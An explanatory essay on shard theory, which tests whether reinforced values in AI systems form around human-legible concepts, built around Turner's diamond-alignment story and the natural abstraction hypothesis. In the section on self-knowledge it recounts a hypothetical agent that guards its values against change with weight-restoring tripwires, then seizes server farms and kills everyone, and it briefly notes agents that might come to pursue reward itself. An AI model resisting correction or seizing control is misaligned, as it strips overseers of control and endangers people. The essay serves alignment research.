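# Shard theory's assumption that reinforced values form around human-legible concepts

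## Shard theory and human-legible concepts

Shard theory is a research program in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that pursue what people intend. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started it in 2022 to explain what a learner ends up valuing after a long history of rewards. They propose that values form piece by piece as "shards", which are influences on decisions that are active only in certain contexts. They applied this idea first to humans, and then to AI systems that learn from reward.

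Much of the writing on shard theory assumes, often without saying so, that shards form around things people have words for, such as juice, friends or diamonds. Turner's October 2022 story about training an AI to make diamonds depends on this assumption, as do plans to instill human values in the same way. The assumption could be wrong even if everything else in shard theory were right.

### Reward, prediction and the world model

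A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. In reinforcement learning the network chooses actions in some environment, and a procedure that the designers wrote hands out a number, the reward, after some of them. A learning rule then adjusts the weights. The rules that matter most here are policy gradients, which make rewarded actions more likely by adjusting the weights that produced them. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the weights θ by

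Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a is the action the network took, π(a | s) is the probability it gave that action, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action likelier in that situation. A positive reward pushes the weights that way, a negative reward pushes them back, and the size of the number sets how far they go. Nothing in the rule tells the network what the reward was for.

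In *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), an early introduction to the program, David Udell argues that reward alone comes too rarely to make a randomly initialized network competent in a complicated environment, so a capable learner also needs self-supervised learning. In self-supervised learning, a network learns without reward to predict some parts of its data from others. For example, it might predict the next word of a text or a hidden patch of a picture. Udell compares this to how people guess what lies at the edge of their vision before looking there, and are sometimes surprised.

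A learner that predicts well has to track how the things around it are related, and the part of it that does this is its world model. The world model contains concepts, which are internal representations that group many situations together and that decisions can depend on. For example, a network that predicts kitchen videos will do better if something inside it responds to the same cup from the front, from behind and half hidden by a plate. Training for prediction favors useful concepts like this one whether or not people have words for them.

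### How a shard grows

Pope and Turner's running example is a baby who likes juice. Sugar on the tongue activates a reward circuit specified by the genome. On their account, the rest of the baby's relevant wiring starts out close to random, so the first mouthful is mostly luck. When the reward arrives, the brain runs some form of credit assignment, a process that determines which recent computations led to the reward and strengthens them. Reward followed by this strengthening is called a reinforcement event.

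Credit assignment can work even if it is crude. Using a lollipop as an example, Udell suggests a rule that strengthens whatever ran during the last thirty seconds, except what was already running before that. The rule is simple enough for a primitive part of the brain. It also strengthens many irrelevant twitches, but these don't reliably come before sugar, so they gain little over time. Reaching for a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field does reliably come before sugar, so it is strengthened repeatedly. If crying brings an adult who brings the red disk into view, credit assignment strengthens the crying too, forming a chain of computations.

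The 2024 review *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* retells the juice version, in which the baby learns to grab at the pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to model where it might be. At that last step, the baby heads for juice it cannot see, so its behavior must depend on what its world model predicts and no longer only on what it sees.

A shard is a computation, strengthened by past reward, that influences decisions in certain contexts. The baby's juice-shard is one example. The LessWrong wiki entry *Shard Theory*, last edited in January 2026, gives nearly the same definition and applies it to both brains and artificial networks. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary of Pope and Turner's work, uses the example of a friendship-shard. A friend's smile triggers reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it ("telling a joke"), and the person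 becomes more inclined to spend time with that friend when the friend is near. Pope and Turner wanted a wider word than "value" because many people have something in them that steers them toward donuts, but few would list donuts among their values. Whether human values form this way is disputed.

The definition of a shard has limitations, several of which Leon Lang examined in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023). It covers computations that were useful for getting reward in the past, whether or not they still are. If someone replaced the reward function with one that never gives reward, some learning rules would leave the agent's behavior unchanged, and it would keep reaching for juice that no longer earns reward. Credit assignment also strengthens some useless actions that happened to come shortly before a reward. The definition excludes these, so an agent has learned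 habits that aren't part of any shard. Shard theory also lacks a procedure for listing the shards in a trained network.

### What reward does to the agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not by default produce reward optimizers, although the word "reward" suggests something the learner wants. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would, for example, choose the brain's reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. Turner writes that reward instead "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Lang extends the metaphor to say that reward need not resemble the agent it shapes, just as a chisel need not look like the statue.

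Turner illustrates his argument with a robot that puts away trash. A person presses a button whenever the robot drops trash in the can, and each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations the network was just running. Those computations were presumably about trash, such as "if the trash detector fires near the center of view, grab". Later the robot correctly learns that button presses change its weights. Turner argues that it still wouldn't go for the button, because none of its strengthened computations lead there. A robot that modeled the consequences would also predict that pressing the button would turn it into something that no longer clears up trash.

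Turner argues that selecting for reward selects just as much for whatever goes along with reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally hard for reaching red objects. This is a good reply to the obvious objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, and so should select for agents that want it. But the same reasoning applies to every correlate of reward, so an argument from selection alone cannot show whether the agent will end up pursuing the goal, red objects or something else.

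Turner's essay originally said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general truth about policy gradients and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The change was needed because the gradient in the formula above points to whatever weight adjustment makes the action more likely, and that adjustment may involve circuitry that had little to do with choosing the action the first time. A reinforcement event therefore constrains behavior more than it constrains the concept behind the behavior. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradients, which adjust actions directly and do not plan through a learned model.

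Outside that setting the claim is weaker. Lang points out that some systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero, search for actions predicted to score well. He also describes a scenario in which a very capable agent with a strong drive to explore becomes curious about the register that stores its reward. The scenario requires eight conditions to hold together, but he finds each reasonable enough to keep the outcome plausible. A commenter in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion from March 2026, expects smarter networks to form a correct abstract concept of reward and then perhaps to pursue it. The dispute over reward is therefore partly about concepts, because an agent may or may not have a representation of reward, like anything else in the world, when the updates arrive.

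### Chan's nine theses

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Pope and Turner's group, boiled the program down to nine theses. He was sympathetic to some of them and skeptical of others. The list was still the starting point when the 2026 discussion asked how shard theory had held up. In plain words:

1. Agents are well described as collections of shards.
2. Shards generally care about concepts inside the agent's world model, and not about raw sensations or about maximizing reward.
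3. Active shards push for plans (they "bid", in the jargon) in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the trained agent pursues.
5. Shards that behave like agents, with goals and strategies, will take control from those that merely react.
6. The values an agent ends up with depend heavily on the path of its training and rather little on its architecture.
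7. Designers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the reward schedule.
8. Goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, is not a problem for alignment.
9. Shard theory is a good model of how human values form.

In Thesis 2, "care about" is shorthand. A shard is a computation, and it cares about juice if how strongly it favors a plan depends on whether the agent predicts that the plan will lead to juice. The baby's juice-shard favors crawling to the kitchen because the predicted result contains juice. If the shard had attached to the sensation of sweetness, a sugar cube would do as well. If it had attached to reward, the ideal outcome would be an electrode in the right part of the brain, with no juice at all. Thesis 2 claims that shards generally form around things like juice rather than around sensations or reward. "Generally"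 allows exceptions, and nobody in the program denies that some shards track sensations.

The thesis also comes with the view that all shards draw on a single world model. Udell is less committed to that. On his account, shards may share feature detectors, or a shard may have its own. A shard with its own detectors has a private way of dividing up the world, which guides behavior only while that shard is active. An agent could thus have a good concept of diamond in the part of it that makes predictions, but also have a shard that never uses that concept.

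Thesis 4 draws on thesis 2. If the agent is motivated by juice but the reward function measures sugar, what the agent pursues can differ from what earns reward. Thesis 7 requires much more, because to shape values reliably, a designer has to predict which value a given reward schedule will produce, and can only state that prediction in human terms.

### The agent's concepts and human concepts

Under Thesis 2, a shard attaches to some concept the agent has, but it isn't part of the thesis that people share that concept. Udell's overview gives a strong form of the first claim, that a shard cannot respond to a concept the network doesn't represent anywhere. This is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether the concepts the network does represent match human ones.

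Suppose designers reward a robot for approaching diamonds in a jeweler's showroom, and the robot's world model came from predicting its own camera footage. One concept that helped with prediction combines how highlights slide across a surface as the camera moves, what kind of background the object tends to lie on, and how much the people in the frame slow down beside it. No language has a word for this concept. Every diamond in the showroom fits it, so each reward strengthens decisions that depend on it, and a shard forms. The robot then behaves as thesis 2 predicts. It remembers where such objects were, goes around a counter to reach one it cannot see, and passes up a near one for two that are farther away. Its shard is tied to a concept in its world model, not to a sensation or to reward. Outside the showroom, however, the concept includes a wet café table with a crowd around it and excludes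 an uncut diamond lying in gravel. Thesis 2 holds here, but the further assumption that the concept is human-legible fails, and the robot's behavior in the showroom would not have revealed this.

The example is hypothetical, and how often real networks behave this way is an empirical question. But it shows that we need separate names for three kinds of concept.

A human-legible concept covers roughly the same things as some human concept, so people can name it and aim at it. A human-legible concept of diamond would cover the stone in a ring, the rough crystal in the ground and the grit on a saw blade. The match can only be rough, since people themselves disagree about edge cases. A concept can be legible in this sense even if an engineer could not find it by looking at the weights.

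A proxy concept matches the intended concept in training but differs from it elsewhere. If every shiny stone in training happens to be a diamond, "shiny stone" is a proxy for diamond, and the two differ when cut glass appears later. People understand "shiny stone", so a proxy can be human-legible and still be the wrong concept.

A non-human abstraction, such as the robot's grouping of highlights, backgrounds and slowing passers-by, matches no concept people have. That grouping also worked as a proxy in the showroom. The term "proxy" concerns what the trainer intended, while "non-human abstraction" concerns what concepts people have. A trainer who suspects the robot has learned "shiny stone" can test this by showing it a piece of glass, but if nobody can name the grouping, the trainer doesn't know what to show the robot.

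The gap is easy to miss in the juice example because the learner is human. The baby's concept of juice will be close to its parents' because the baby has the same kind of brain and lives in the same kitchen, so the question of whose concept the shard attached to never comes up. We can therefore infer little from the example about a learner built differently, unless something like the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. This hypothesis holds that many different learners of the same world converge on the same high-level concepts, including many human ones.

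The other problem is that people tell these stories in English. "If trash is near, grab it" stands in for a change to a few million numbers. Turner acknowledged this in his essay on reward. He asked how he could know that English was suitable, answered that he had only his own concepts to reason with, and went ahead while warning of the "potential treacheries of anglicizing imaginary gradient updates". Udell was franker about the likely result. He hoped for an agent with some shards for human values "alongside a lot of other random alien nonsense shards".

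## The diamond training story and its four assumptions about concepts

Turner's diamond story describes, stage by stage, how designers might get a shard to attach to a concept they chose in advance. The goal itself is older than shard theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a program that would make about as much diamond as physics allows if someone ran it on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. (His page first said three, until a reader asked whether it should be four.)

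With such a goal, designers don't have to convey anything as complicated as human values, and with unlimited computing power they don't have to worry about efficiency. Yudkowsky argued that the problem is still very hard. If he is right, the difficulty of alignment can't come only from the complexity of human values.

Part of the remaining difficulty concerns concepts. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two ways in which a programmer could fail to write "make diamonds" into an agent. The programmer might be wrong about what diamond ultimately consists of. Or the programmer might know that and still be unable to find the diamonds inside the agent's model of the world, because the agent built the model in a format nobody chose. Asking for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, since the agent can take over its own camera and show itself some.

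In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner kept the goal of making diamonds but dropped the impossible computer. His agent is a robot with a neural network, and it has to make a lot of diamonds rather than as many as possible. Like Yudkowsky, he chose diamonds so that he could test an alignment method without deciding what kind of future people want. The method would succeed even if the AI killed everyone, provided that it went on to make diamonds and not something merely correlated with them in training.

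In December 2022 Turner added a note that the story does not aim at a diamond maximizer, because an agent that settles on optimizing one such quantity seems to him "extremely hard and anti-natural". He had already called maximizing diamonds "a seriously mistaken subproblem choice" in a discussion with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose post *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* criticized the story. Soares thought the original problem was worth posing because a solution would show how to aim a mind at a target in general.

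The lower goal, an agent that makes many diamonds among other things, can also be met if the agent's concept of diamond differs slightly from ours. A maximizer would look for whatever scores highest under its concept, so a small mismatch could determine what it fills the universe with.

### Four assumptions

Turner did not list what his story takes for granted about concepts, but it depends on four claims:

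1. Existence: the agent has a concept of diamond that covers roughly what the human concept covers.
2. Attachment: reward strengthens decisions that depend on this concept, and not mainly decisions that depend on some other concept that fits the training situations equally well.
3. Control: the concept keeps driving the agent's decisions as the agent learns more.
4. Reflection: once the agent understands its own values and can change them, the concept still fixes what it pursues.

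They come in at different stages of training, and any of them could fail even if the earlier ones held.

### Training the robot

Training begins with self-supervised learning on several kinds of data, which gives the network a world model before it receives any reward. The designers then add a memory that persists over time and an output that moves a body. They train the network to imitate recordings of people acting in simulation, then transfer the skills to a real robot. The data contains more diamonds than usual, and some recordings show people walking toward diamonds because they want them.

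The existence assumption has to hold here. Turner writes that the diamond abstraction should exist "insofar as we buy the natural abstractions hypothesis". He also gives two reasons to expect it that don't depend on the whole hypothesis. The people in the recordings act on their own concept of diamond, so the same concept is useful for copying them, and the extra diamonds in the data make the concept more useful for prediction. Designers can control both factors, but neither guarantees that the network will learn the concept. A network could predict a great deal of diamond footage with a grouping like the showroom robot's, and it could copy a person walking to a ring by tracking where that person is looking. One commenter on the story thought Turner was "vastly overestimating the naturalness of the diamond abstraction".

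The designers then train the robot with policy-gradient reinforcement learning, rewarding it for going near a diamond. The robot already approaches diamonds some of the time because it has copied people who do, so there is behavior to reinforce. Turner expects the updates to build a rule like "IF diamond seen, THEN move towards it", since the network already has both halves and only has to connect them. He concedes that the same rewards could also strengthen rules about gems, shiny objects or objects in general. To prevent this, the designers include contrast cases, such as a sapphire where the diamond was, and penalize the robot for approaching. He imagined between 50 and 1,000 trials.

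This early in training, the robot doesn't know about the training process, so it cannot approach diamonds for show while caring about something else. Its behavior in front of a sapphire therefore reflects what its decisions depend on, which is why Turner calls the updates "honest". This protects the attachment assumption against pretense, but the robot could still end up with the wrong concept by coincidence, as the showroom robot did.

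The attachment assumption also covers which goal involving diamonds the robot acquires. In the discussion under the story, John Wentworth, who has developed much of the thinking on natural abstractions, pointed out that arguably none of this training rewards the robot for bringing more diamond into existence. He expected it to want to be near diamonds, and thought it might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding the robot for increasing the amount of diamond. Turner agreed that designers could add this to the training, but he expected an agent that wants to acquire diamonds to start making them anyway. As an example of values extending to things that were never rewarded, he said he thinks it would be cool to build Dyson swarms, vast arrays of solar collectors around a star, although nobody ever rewarded him for building one. The comparison is weakened by the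 fact that people are rewarded for making many things from childhood on, and the robot has not been. The failure Wentworth described could happen even if the robot's values form around human concepts, because "being near a diamond" and "more diamond in the world" are both concepts that people have, and the robot may end up valuing the wrong one.

The robot then learns to plan, if it hasn't already picked this up from people. Computations that are better at reaching diamonds get more reinforcement, and the designers offer the robot gambles. Taking two diamonds for certain brings negative reward, and taking a 50% chance of five brings positive reward. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so this teaches the robot to go for more diamonds. Turner notes that it may also create a weak shard for reward itself. Using these gambles assumes that the robot's diamond concept includes a quantity,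 but the story doesn't specify which one. Five diamond chips count as more than two diamond boulders if the quantity is the number of stones, but not if it is mass.

After this, the tasks get harder. The robot goes from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving increasingly difficult mazes in the real world. Each task ends with the robot near a diamond and receiving reward. The chess and mazes are meant to make the agent smarter, and the diamond is meant to keep the diamond-shard growing. Turner expects other shards to form too, including one for seeking power, which helps with many tasks. But he expects the diamond-shard to gain the most, because diamonds are present at every reinforcement event. The robot also finishes a task at every reinforcement event, though, and by the logic of Turner's own essay on reward, training selects for that equally hard. Part of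 his answer is that the diamond-shard already exists when the harder tasks begin, so he relies heavily on the order of training.

Meanwhile the network's world model keeps improving as it learns to predict. It may develop concepts that work better than "diamond" and that people would not recognize, so the control assumption has to hold from here on. Turner argues that gradient starvation will keep the diamond concept in control. Decisions based on it already earn the reward, so rival concepts get little learning signal. This has to hold for a long time, since Arbital notes that an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics.

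### Self-knowledge and the settling of values

At some point the agent has to predict its own decisions, because what it sees next depends on them. Turner's example is a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they don't know this about themselves and their way out of the house takes them past a bag, they will wrongly predict that they will leave without eating. For similar reasons, the agent learns which shards influence which decisions, and later how training changes them.

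An agent motivated mostly by diamonds will then predict that losing this motivation would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids changes that would cause the loss. Turner suggests it might set up tripwires that restore an earlier copy of its weights if its values drift. In the story, it also takes over the world's server farms and kills everyone, which removes possible competitors and gives it time to improve itself carefully.

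The agent uses its own concept to predict whether a change would mean fewer diamonds, so it will protect whatever concept it has at this point. If reward attached to "shiny stone", or if some unnamed grouping replaced the diamond concept during the mazes, the agent would defend that just as skillfully. Self-protection therefore doesn't support the assumptions about existence or attachment, and it helps with control only once the agent understands its own training.

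By the end, the agent has separate shards for acquiring diamonds, being near them, seeing them and producing them. It also has shards for power, reward and games, and a weak one for human approval. These shards sometimes conflict. For example, the shard for seeing diamonds might lead the agent to look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere, when it could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones later. Turner expects the shards to resolve such conflicts through a "values handshake", after which the agent acts on one stable set of preferences. He expects these preferences to favor making a great many diamonds, because the shard for acquiring diamonds has been reinforced the most of the diamond shards.

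Soares doubted that the result would be real diamond. In his reply on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner asked why a strong diamond-shard would accept a plan that leads to no actual diamond when it could bid against the plan. This is a good answer if the shard has the human concept of diamond. If it doesn't, its standard for "actual diamond" will differ from ours, and it will have no reason to bid against a universe full of something else. Turner also made his prediction conditional on there being "a strong diamond shard at time of values handshake", so his argument about reflection assumes that existence, attachment and control already hold.

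### Diamonds without a definition

Turner claims that his story, unlike Yudkowsky's problem, doesn't require an exact definition of diamond that specifies how pure one must be or which arrangements of atoms count. He reasons that the more strongly the network represents a diamond nearby, the more it favors approaching, so the robot is drawn most strongly to prototypical diamonds, the clear and central examples, and less to doubtful ones. If the same shard still governs a smarter version of the agent, that agent will steer toward futures containing prototypical diamonds, however it would classify doubtful cases. Turner adds that some people come to value diamonds without a precise definition or a precise reward system, so it must be possible.

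If this works, it removes some of the difficulties on Arbital's list. The programmer doesn't have to locate diamonds inside the agent's world model, because the learning rule strengthens whichever concept is already guiding the rewarded decisions. Some edge cases also matter little. Arbital asks whether an agent that learns about neutrons would still count carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. An agent that is satisfied with ordinary diamonds can make them without answering that question.

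But every concept has its own prototypes. For the showroom robot, the clearest example might be a brightly lit ring on dark velvet with three people standing still in front of it. The robot needs no definition either, and it would steer toward its prototypes as Turner describes. His argument shows that a concept's vague edges are mostly harmless when its center is in the right place, which again depends on existence and attachment.

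The input that activates a concept most strongly can also differ from the concept's most typical example. An odd pattern might activate a network's diamond detector more than any diamond does, and an agent that plans well could search for such patterns. Turner replies by imagining someone who considers a plan to find whatever would make them feel most strongly that they are spending time with friends. They can predict that this plan ends in daydreaming, with no friends present, so the part of them that values friends rejects it. Likewise, he argues, an agent reflective enough to think of fooling its own detector will also see that this produces no diamonds. He allows that agents might fool their detectors slightly by accident.

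Another commenter asked how this differs from thinking for a long time, since a wide enough search through plans will also find ones the agent wrongly rates highly. Turner was confident there is a difference but said he was still working out the answer in later posts. His reply about friends works against a detector that misfires on things the rest of the agent knows aren't diamonds. It doesn't help if the agent's best concept of diamond covers the wrong things, because then no other part of the agent will notice the mistake.

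### Turner's open questions

Turner ended the story with five questions that he called major and not exhaustive:

1. Is the shard theory picture broadly appropriate?
2. How can designers ensure that the diamond abstraction forms?
3. How can they ensure that the diamond-shard forms?
4. How can they ensure that this shard generalizes, and connects to the agent's model of itself well enough that other shards don't remove it?
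5. How can they avoid a catastrophic change in the agent's picture of the world when it suddenly becomes much more reflective?

Question 1 is about shard theory as a whole. Turner thought humans were evidence for it, but warned that AI systems will not have the same built-in tendencies in what they learn. Questions 2 and 3 correspond to the existence and attachment assumptions, which he considered easier to check because what they describe happens early in training. Researchers could look inside systems much weaker than the one in the story, and he expected the stronger system's early training to go similarly. He thought question 4 was trickier and would probably need a better theory of how values form.

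Question 5, about reflection, raises the kind of problem that Peter de Blanc (2011) had earlier called an ontological crisis. His example is an agent whose goal depends on temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum picture, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is unclear what its goal refers to. In Turner's version, an agent might believe that it is a robot, then realize that it is software running across a server farm. Its shard for being near diamonds formed around a body that could stand next to them, and a server farm has no obvious equivalent. Turner thought that more thinking would resolve this, helped by answers to the other four questions.

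Question 4 comes closest to the control assumption, but it is about other shards removing the diamond-shard, not about a better concept gradually replacing "diamond" inside it. Turner treated gradient starvation as the answer to this second problem. One commenter was less sure, suggesting that the agent's own wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing stopping a drift toward "more and more alien-yet-effective abstractions". If so, the concept would be unprotected for much of training.

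Turner found his questions encouraging because they look like ordinary research problems. Some other approaches need a grading rule that stays correct for every plan a superintelligent system could think of, which he regarded as hopeless. His story needs good reward signals only in the situations the robot encounters. His main dispute with Wentworth became how good those signals have to be.

He said that he had made up many of the story's details and that many would turn out to be wrong. He also thought that AI of human-level generality was more likely to come from language models than from the reinforcement learning he described. He presented the story as a template that he expected to work "for some foreseeably good design choices", and said he would be surprised to learn that it was unworkable. In his exchange with Soares, he agreed that getting the diamond-shard to form properly is hard,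 and called this "a primary way I expect the story to go wrong". But he thought that fairly simple interventions would plausibly solve it, so he considered it a research question and not a fatal flaw.

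## Why an agent might already have the human concept

The existence assumption, that the robot already has the human concept of a diamond, has to hold before the robot receives its first reward. Turner gave three reasons for it in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*: the robot shares a world with people, its training data contains many diamonds, and it learns to imitate people.

The first reason is that the agent and humans share a world. Diamonds scratch glass, conduct heat well and bend light strongly for any observer, so a network that has to predict what happens around diamonds benefits from tracking what they have in common. That gives us reason to expect some useful grouping, but to expect the human one we also need the natural abstraction hypothesis.

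The argument from diamond-rich data is partly independent of the hypothesis. More footage of diamonds makes finer distinctions worth learning, but it doesn't determine where the network draws them. It helps that people produced the data. Turner assumes a network that learns from several kinds of data, presumably including text, so it probably has to predict the word "diamond". To predict captions well, it must learn when people use the word, even if the human grouping is arbitrary and no other kind of mind would use it.

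Imitation depends least on the hypothesis, because the recorded movements reflect whatever guides a person toward a ring. But to rule out the shortcut of following the person's gaze, the recordings would have to include cases such as people turning away from a piece of glass.

Turner's recordings also come from simulations, where a diamond is a textured shape with no carbon. And people walk toward what they take to be a diamond. So the two reasons that don't depend on the hypothesis could still give the robot the wrong human-legible concept, such as "what a shopper would take for a diamond".

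### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Natural Abstractions*, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, treats the claim that minds converge on similar abstractions as separate from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions, so the mathematics could be wrong even if minds do converge.

A forum post, *The natural abstraction hypothesis*, splits the main claim into three parts:

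1. Abstractability: the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these small summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds will come to use them.

A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything they will ever notice about it from its size, shape, color and position. This is an example of abstractability, which is hard to dispute. Turner's story also depends on the other two parts of the hypothesis, and they must hold for diamond in particular. The hypothesis could be true of other concepts, such as trees, without being true of diamond.

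One of the main arguments for convergence comes from language. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay on Wentworth's approach, counts the possible rules for sorting one-megabyte pictures into "dog" and "not dog". There are 2^(2^8,000,000) of them, so picking out one by labeled examples alone would take around 2^8,000,000 examples. Yet people work out what someone means by "dog" from between one and five. They must therefore do nearly all of the work of learning the concept before they hear the word, by noticing patterns in the world that other people have noticed too.

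This is convincing about people, but as in the juice example, it may hold partly because people share a kind of brain and body. Chairs, for example, vary enormously in shape and material, and we group them together because one human body can sit on them. A machine that never sits would have little use for the concept, unless it had to predict the behavior of people who do.

### A lump of diamond

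Wentworth's mathematical version, which he developed with David Lorell, concerns latents. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing it directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent once Λ is known, so P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].
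- Redundancy: each part alone nearly determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

Here H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits, and ε is a small allowed error. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk give almost no information about a distant one.

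In a lump of diamond, the parts could be two grains from opposite ends, each a tenth of a millimeter across, and the candidate latent is the fact that the lump is diamond. Redundancy holds because each grain contains more than 10¹⁷ atoms, and their arrangement shows what the material is.

Mediation holds less well. Knowing that the lump is diamond explains why both grains have the same hardness, density and spacing between atoms. But it doesn't explain why both grains are at the same temperature or, if the lump is a single crystal, why their rows of atoms run in the same direction. One grain therefore still carries information about the other, so the natural latent over this lump includes its temperature and the direction of its rows as well as the human concept of diamond.

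We have to compare many stones to separate the kind of material from the details of one stone. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes this sort of comparison with two large random sets of dogs, perhaps a thousand in each. Either set gives a decent estimate of what dogs are generally like, and given those general facts, the sets are roughly independent. The same holds for two large sets of diamonds, although the method looks circular, since someone has to decide which stones belong in the sets. The essay acknowledges this and turns to clustering to resolve it.

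The size of the parts also matters. A single carbon atom could come from a diamond, a pencil or a breath of air, so information about the material isn't redundant across single atoms. A commenter on the essay raised this problem for dogs, and the reply called it an active research topic. Diamond is an easy case because its structure repeats, so a small cluster of atoms is enough to identify it. A precisely engineered machine in which every piece is different is much harder.

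Some systems have no natural latent, such as three flips of a biased coin. The bias explains everything the flips have in common, but one flip isn't enough to determine it, and no other variable qualifies either. With a thousand flips split into two halves, the bias does qualify, because either half is enough to estimate it closely.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use entirely different latents. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then hers is a function of his. They also prove the converse, that Alice's latent must be natural to guarantee this for every such latent Bob might use.

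In the lump example, Bob's latent must account for everything the two grains have in common, or the grains would still be correlated given that latent. Either grain alone reveals whether the lump is diamond, so that fact is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. This step uses only the redundancy of "diamond", so it holds even though the full natural latent was a larger bundle.

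When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Suppose a lump is equally likely to be diamond or glass, which is one bit of uncertainty. If closely examining one grain gives the right answer 99% of the time, the redundancy error is about 0.08 bits. A robot whose latent fully explains what the grains share then has at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty left, so its latent must contain most of the information about whether the lump is diamond or glass.

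Suppose instead that the parts are two glimpses of a stone through a camera, and that the stone is either diamond or an imitation so good that a judgment from one glimpse is right only 80% of the time. The redundancy error is now about 0.72 bits, and the bound is 1.44 bits. Because there was only one bit to learn, the theorem guarantees nothing.

Even in the favorable case, the guarantee covers only what information the robot has, not how the robot stores it. Bob's latent could be a complete copy of the first grain, a possibility Wentworth and Lorell use in their proof. The copy satisfies mediation and determines whether the lump is diamond. But Bob would still have to work out the answer from it, so the copy doesn't give a shard something that decisions can readily depend on.

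Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents directly. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains what the parts have in common, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to store it. They present this as an intuition, and their theorems don't cover it.

### Diamonds and things that look like diamonds

The commenter who thought Turner was overestimating the naturalness of diamond didn't have time to explain why, but the camera example suggests a possible reason. Each glimpse of a stone shows whether it looks like a diamond, while few show whether it is made of carbon. For a robot that learns mostly from video, "looks like a diamond" may therefore satisfy the redundancy condition better than "is a diamond".

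Wentworth made a similar point in the discussion under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. He thought the category of things that look like diamonds was "probably at least as natural an abstraction as diamond". Real diamonds and convincing fakes behave alike in many situations, and people use them in similar jewelry. He therefore wouldn't be surprised if the robot already had a concept that covered both.

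This objection is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the robot's concept could be natural, human-legible and widely shared and still include cubic zirconia. The robot could also have a second concept that excludes it, and the outcome would then depend on which concept the rewards strengthen.

The designers can make the concept of real diamond more natural for the robot by including data in which the difference between diamond and its imitations matters. Diamond cuts materials that glass cannot, and it draws heat away from a fingertip faster. Laboratories also test stones, and buyers pay much more for real ones, so a network that predicts what jewelers, insurers and thieves do has to keep track of which stones are real. A concept that otherwise matters little can become important for prediction simply because people act on it. Turner asked for data with many diamonds,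 but data that also included many exposed fakes would serve him better.

Wentworth also noted that having the concept of a diamond isn't the same as having the concepts of approaching one or producing one. The robot has to build those from parts, like phrases from words, and he thought the length of the phrase mattered. Turner replied that he already saw it this way.

### Whether separately trained models converge

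If the hypothesis is right, networks that different people train in different ways should end up with similar internal representations. Turner's own evidence is indirect. In a footnote he cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that networks with different architectures learn the examples in standard datasets in a similar order. He also notes that crows and human babies reach developmental milestones in roughly the same order. But two learners can learn the same examples first while using different concepts, and *Let's Agree to Agree* also showed that the pattern can disappear with artificial datasets.

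Most of the recent debate concerns a stronger proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues made in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even if one learned from pictures and another from text, because they all approach the statistical structure of the same world. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models represent the same items as similar. Nobody rewarded these models for using any particular concept, so convergence would support Turner's claim that the concept exists before the rewards begin.

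There are two common ways to measure similarity between models. Global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare the whole pattern of similarities among many inputs, and a score of 1 means the two patterns match. Neighborhood measures take one input at a time, list its nearest neighbors in each model, and count how many appear on both lists.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks deeper or wider can raise these similarity scores even if the networks haven't learned anything more in common. The paper corrected for this by using shuffled data to estimate how high each score would be by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbors remained, including between image and text models, but not agreement about the distances between those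 neighbors.

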